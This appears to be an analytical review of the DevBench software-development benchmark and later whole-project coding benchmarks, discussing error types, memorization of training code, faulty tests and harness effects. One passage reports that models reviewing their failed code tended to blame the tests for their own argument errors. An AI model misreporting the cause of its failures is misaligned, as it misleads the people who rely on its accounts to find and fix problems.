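When a build stops early, any other mistakes in the code can stay hidden until the build works, so correct build files might have fixed fewer than 90% of the programs.

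In the March 2024 version of the paper, Li and colleagues also report wrong function arguments, such as a missing value that the function needs, in 20% of the repositories they examined for GPT-4-Turbo, 20% for DeepSeek-Coder-33B and 30% for CodeLlama-34B. In 20% of repositories, models misunderstood more advanced features, including object-oriented ones. For example, they tried to use parts of a class marked as private, which code outside the class cannot access.

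The paper does not report how many repositories this covered. If there were ten, the difference between 20% and 30% would be one repository. The revised version describes the same kinds of error but omits these percentages.

Argument errors also remained after review, because models tended to attribute the failures to the tests. This may help explain why execution feedback did not improve the two open models' scores, but Li and colleagues do not report how often models did this.

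Other mistakes may be due as much to the set-up as to the models. Some programs used variables that did not exist or referred wrongly to other files. Li and colleagues link these errors to writing the programs one file after another.

The paper does not report how Li and colleagues sorted the errors, how many people read the code, or whether a second reader checked the categories. Two readers might classify the same failed call differently, one as wrong arguments and the other as a misunderstood class, so the percentages are rough impressions. The list is still a useful guide to what could go wrong with these models, and the finding on build files is specific enough for others to check.

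### Memory of the original code

DevBench's repositories were public on GitHub before the benchmark existed, so models may have seen them in training. Li and colleagues found a sign of this in the tests that models wrote for two Python projects. Annotators had removed small files that affect how one part of a program imports code from another, and the file tree given to the models showed the new structure. Larger models such as GPT-4-Turbo still imported code as the original projects did, and their tests often crashed.

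This is evidence of exposure because the models' instructions did not mention the old structure. It isn't conclusive, because the removed files are very common in Python, and a model could respond as if they existed even in a project that was not in its training data. Running the same test on unpublished projects would distinguish between these explanations, but Li and colleagues do not report doing so.

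It is also unclear whether memorization raised or lowered the scores. A model that has memorized a project can reproduce working code or predict what a function will return, which helps where the benchmark's version matches the original but causes errors where annotators changed something. Each project counts for one twentieth of the unit-testing score, so crashes in both projects could lower a model's score by up to ten percentage points.

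### Good designs and failing programs

GPT-4-Turbo looked much stronger in design than in implementation. It won 23 of its 24 design comparisons and tied the other, but its code passed only 7.1% of the weighted acceptance tests. The models ranked in largely the same order on both tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, for instance, was level with GPT-3.5-Turbo in design and almost level in implementation, at 4.4% against 4.2%.

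A win rate depends on the opponent. Beating GPT-3.5-Turbo shows that a design is better than GPT-3.5-Turbo's, but both could leave out something the program needs. A design for the converter might be clearer than its rival and still have nowhere to store the conversion factors.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote its code from the reference inputs rather than its own designs, so the implementation scores don't show whether those designs were good enough. A direct test would have one model build a program from each of two competing designs, then run the acceptance tests that depend only on the PRD. Li and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear whether the winning designs would have produced working programs.

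## What later benchmarks and newer agents show

A brief search found no DevBench scores for models released after 2024, though some may exist. The evidence on newer systems comes from other benchmarks, several of which cite DevBench to explain how they differ from it.

### DevBench among other benchmarks

Few benchmarks test anything that happens before coding starts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*, reviewed 178 benchmarks for models that write code and sorted them by phase of development. About 61% tested implementation, 5% requirements and 3% design. The design benchmarks they list cover only user interfaces and algorithms, and the interface benchmarks test finding or summarizing existing screens, not designing new ones.

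In their survey, Wang and colleagues found no public benchmark for software architecture. DevBench's class diagrams and file trees cover part of software architecture, but they put benchmarks that span several phases in a separate group of six, so their figure for design benchmarks would leave DevBench out anyway. The survey lists a DevEval under code generation, but this appears to be Jia Li's benchmark.

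Later descriptions of DevBench vary in accuracy. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as testing four stages independently, each with reference inputs. This is correct, except that it merges the two testing tasks into one stage. John Yang co-wrote both papers.

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also describes DevBench as testing separate stages, scored partly by running code and partly by an LLM judge. It adds that DevBench does not ask models to write a complete project, including its packaging and build files, without seeing the acceptance tests. That is broadly fair, although the models tested on DevBench did write build files for the C, C++ and Java projects.

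*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is less reliable on this point. Its comparison table marks "DevEval" as neither running the complete system nor giving detailed feedback, defined as error types or partial credit. Its description of staged tasks with UML diagrams as reference inputs fits DevBench, but its reference list points to Jia Li's benchmark. Both marks are wrong for DevBench, which runs whole programs in its acceptance tests, gives partial credit and has an execution-feedback mode. However, all of DevBench's published results use reference inputs.

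*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) repeats an averaging mistake from DevBench, which used the wrong JavaScript entry, and lists the benchmark's projects at about 413 lines on average instead of 378.

*From What to How* (He, Chen and Cao, 2026) raises a more serious criticism, that a model might recall the code instead of working it out, because all 22 projects are open source and anyone can find 13 of them on GitHub by name. The projects are indeed open source. A high score is harder to interpret when projects are easy to find, though that doesn't prove that a model memorized them.

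For the DesBench benchmark, He and colleagues wrote 30 small Java projects. Two people compared each model's class diagram with a reference diagram, whereas DevBench used an LLM judge to choose the better of two designs. The seven models were good at identifying classes, with F1 scores of up to 0.85. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and 1 is perfect.) They scored only 0.42 to 0.59 on operations, the things each class can do. Comparing designs with a reference shows where models are weak, which a win rate does not, but it can penalize a good design that differs from the reference.

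The models also struggled to write correct code from a class diagram alone, and did better with code skeletons. DevBench supplies class diagrams at the implementation stage, so its reference designs may have helped models less than one would expect.

### How the tests changed

Most of the newer whole-project benchmarks test agents, which are models that can use tools such as a terminal and a file editor over many steps. The agent starts with a written specification and an empty folder. To build a unit converter, for example, it would have to decide on the files and classes as well as write the code. Its early mistakes carry over into later steps because it isn't given reference inputs.

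Even benchmarks that emphasize starting from nothing don't always require it. ProjDevBench provides part of the code for some of its 20 tasks. Lu and colleagues report separate averages for tasks with and without starting code, from which one can calculate that only five tasks start from an empty folder.

Sessions have also become much longer. DevBench allowed one round of review. Zeng and colleagues built an agent that reads the requirements, writes code and tests, runs the tests, and keeps debugging until they pass. On ProjDevBench, agents averaged 138 turns per problem. Scores tended to be lower when agents took more turns (rank correlation −0.67), probably because harder problems take longer.

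An agent that can run a compiler before submitting can catch many of the mistakes that stopped DevBench's models. Li and colleagues traced about 90% of compilation and execution errors in C, C++ and Java to the build files. On ProjDevBench, where most tasks are in C++, only 80 of 1,284 rejected submissions (about 6%) had compile errors, while 740 gave wrong answers. The 90% and 6% figures measure different things, but they suggest that getting a program to build is no longer the main obstacle.

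Tests in later benchmarks depend less on a program's internal structure. Ding and colleagues write new tests for each task because a project's original tests may call private functions that a correct new version doesn't need. Yang and colleagues give the agent an "Interface Contract" that fixes the public commands and function names, and leave the rest of the design open. In both benchmarks, the agent does not see the tests or their results while it works.

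Finally, both benchmarks use full resolution, or pass@1, as their main measure. This is the share of tasks on which a single attempt passes every hidden test. Ding and colleagues argue that one missing behaviour can make a program unusable, and that partial scores depend on how finely the requirements are divided into tests. Full resolution also shows how many projects a model finished, which DevBench's line-weighted averages do not. However, one faulty test can cause a correct solution to be counted as a failure.

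E2E-SWE and Zero2Repo leave out some of what DevBench measured. Both install the necessary packages in advance, so they don't test environment setup. They also don't score designs separately.

### E2E-SWE

Meta published E2E-SWE in October 2026. It has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages, including 103 in Python. Each task comes from a GitHub project, and the median project has 7,360 lines of code.

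For each task, a software engineer works with a language model to write the hidden tests first, then a specification that covers everything the tests check. A second model reviews the tests without seeing the specification, and a third compares the tests with the specification without seeing the original project. Agents then attempt the task, and a reviewer examines each failed test to decide whether the program or the test was at fault. Another model repairs any faults in the task, and the cycle repeats.

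The agent works offline for up to four hours and must write a script that installs its program. The evaluator copies the code into a fresh environment, runs the script and then runs the tests, so a program that depends on anything left behind in the agent's session will fail.

Ding and colleagues ran 13 models four times each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, fully resolving 67.7% of tasks, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 65.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 61.2%. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the lowest, 11.7%. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same year as Opus 5, resolved 22.6%, although it ran at a lower reasoning setting. For the two models tested at several settings, more reasoning raised the score until it levelled off near the highest settings.

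To estimate how many failures were caused by the benchmark itself, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 examine every failed test from one full run of each of four models. Of 744 attempts, 29 (3.9%) included at least one failure that Claude attributed to the task. Ignoring those failures would have turned 16 attempts into successes, or roughly 4% of all unsuccessful attempts, based on the models' average scores.

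The audit's result is reassuring but not conclusive. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the four models tested, and the paper does not break down the verdicts by model. The audit uses the method the researchers had already used to repair the tasks, so it would tend to miss any faults that method can't detect. Ding and colleagues note that the judge may also err in the other direction, by calling a task faulty when the required behaviour is in fact spread across several parts of the specification. And because the audit covers only failures, it can't find incorrect programs that passed.

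### Low scores from faulty tests

Ding and colleagues took these precautions partly because others had found problems in established benchmarks. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench already checked by people. OpenAI found serious problems with the tests or problem descriptions in 59.4% of these tasks, which could cause correct solutions to fail. The auditors chose tasks that models kept failing, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But these tasks determine how far a strong model falls short of 100%.

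A similar problem may explain the results on *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), in which agents build 104 Python projects from written specifications and are scored with the original projects' tests. Ding and colleagues ran their 13 models on it with the same agent program and reasoning settings. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Fully resolved on E2E-SWE | Fully resolved on NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|---|
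| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 12.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 8.7% |

Every model did worse on NL2Repo-Bench, although its projects are smaller. Their reported median length is between 1,500 and 4,000 lines. Twelve of the 13 models also wrote less per attempt on it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower there than Gemini 3.6 Flash, despite resolving five times as many tasks on E2E-SWE.

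Ding and colleagues suggest that vague requirements and overly strict tests make many of the NL2Repo-Bench tasks practically impossible. This is plausible, because difficulty alone would not normally erase such a large difference between models. But they inferred this without auditing the tasks, and they have an interest in showing that their own benchmark is better.

DevBench could have the same problem. Li and colleagues confirmed that the original programs pass the tests, but this does not show that someone working only from the documents could write a program that passes. They do not report checking whether the documents specify everything the tests require. Because models receive partial credit, a faulty test usually removes only a fraction of a project's score, except in the repositories with a single acceptance test.

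### Code copied from memory

Working offline prevents an agent from looking up the original project, but not from remembering it. Ding and colleagues measured this by dividing each program into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and calculating the share that also appear in the original:

`containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|`

G is the collection of 12-token sequences in the model's code, and R is the collection in the reference code. A score of 100% would mean that every 12-token sequence in the model's code also occurs in the reference code.

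Some models reproduced large amounts of the original code. In one run of the 186 tasks, more than half of the sequences matched the original on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, 25 for Claude Opus 5, 24 for Claude Opus 4.8, four for Kimi K3 and two for Claude Sonnet 5. The other eight models never exceeded half on any task. The highest match on a single task was about 98% for each of Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

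This is much more direct evidence of memorization than DevBench's example of models importing code in the old way. But memorization seems to have affected the scores only slightly. Claude Opus 5 resolved the heavily matched tasks 9.6 percentage points more often than the other tasks, Opus 4.8 5.3 points more often, and Fable 5 0.6 points less often. By calculation, leaving out the heavily matched tasks would lower Opus 5's score by only about 1.3 points.

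A model that remembers how a project works but writes the code in its own words will show little overlap on this measure, so a low figure doesn't prove that a model worked only from the specification.

### Zero2Repo

Zero2Repo, also from October 2026, is much smaller, with 17 tasks. Nine are in Python and the rest are in TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. Language models draft the specifications and tests from real projects. Before releasing a task, Yang and colleagues check that an adapted version of the original program passes and that deliberately faulty versions fail, much as in mutation analysis.

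They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its session. Each combination had one attempt per task and a two-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, solved 15 of the 17 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, a harness that works with many companies' models, solved 14. The two weakest combinations solved one task each.

The first 11 tasks come from well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training. GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 10 of those 11 and 5 of the other 6, so familiarity does not obviously explain its result, although 6 tasks are too few to be sure.

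Of the 306 attempts, 172 failed and scored zero, but many of these produced a program that was nearly right. The evaluator ran all the tests for 121 of the failed attempts, and 95 of those programs passed at least 90% of them. GPT-6 Astra's two failures in Codex passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. The other 51 failed attempts have no complete test results, mostly because the agent ran out of time (28) or stopped without submitting anything (19).

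GPT-6 Astra solved 12 tasks in OpenCode, three fewer than in Codex. Yang and colleagues conclude that a result must be identified by its harness as well as its model, but acknowledge that they did not measure how much results vary between runs. The model solved four tasks only in Codex and one only in OpenCode. If the harnesses were equally good, five differing outcomes would split at least this unevenly about three times in eight. In OpenCode, the model also passed at least 98% of the tests on every task it failed, so a few tests account for the whole gap.

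Other evidence on harnesses is mixed. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's results varied by less than 1% across three harnesses. On ProjDevBench, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 77.9 out of 100 in Codex and 57.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, again with one attempt per problem. Some pairings of model and harness clearly work worse than others, but there is no standard way to correct for this. DevBench's scores also come from models working in a particular system, the extended version of ChatDev.

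### Comparison with DevBench

Current agents can complete projects far larger than any in DevBench. The median E2E-SWE project is about 19 times as long as the average DevBench project. Even the tenth-percentile project has 2,398 lines, three times as many as DevBench's largest. The agents' own programs are generally shorter than the originals, but they still have to do everything the tests check. GPT-4-Turbo's 7.1% on implementation in 2024 therefore does not indicate what models can do now.

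We can't infer from this that Claude Opus 5 would score 68%, or any other particular figure, on DevBench. DevBench's reference designs, reliance on exact names, partial credit and weighting by length could all change the result. Converting scores between even similar benchmarks could be misleading: GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.2% on one and 7.7% on another, though both require building a complete project from a specification.

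DevBench and DesBench both tested the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo on writing acceptance tests from the requirements and the source code, then ran those tests on a reference program. The model scored 11.7% on DevBench. On DesBench, 96% of its tests compiled, and the reference program passed 79% of those. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the projects, the instructions or the scoring.

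Strong results on new projects do not carry over to existing ones either. Liu and colleagues asked agents to make 43 changes to established company software. The accepted, human-approved versions changed a median of 1,465 lines. An LLM judge checked the agents' code against 750 requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average score, 78 out of 100, but fully delivered only six of the 43 changes. The accepted versions averaged 98, so the standard was achievable. Across the eight main models, 72% of the lost credit was for functions that were missing or parts that the agent had not connected to the rest of the software.
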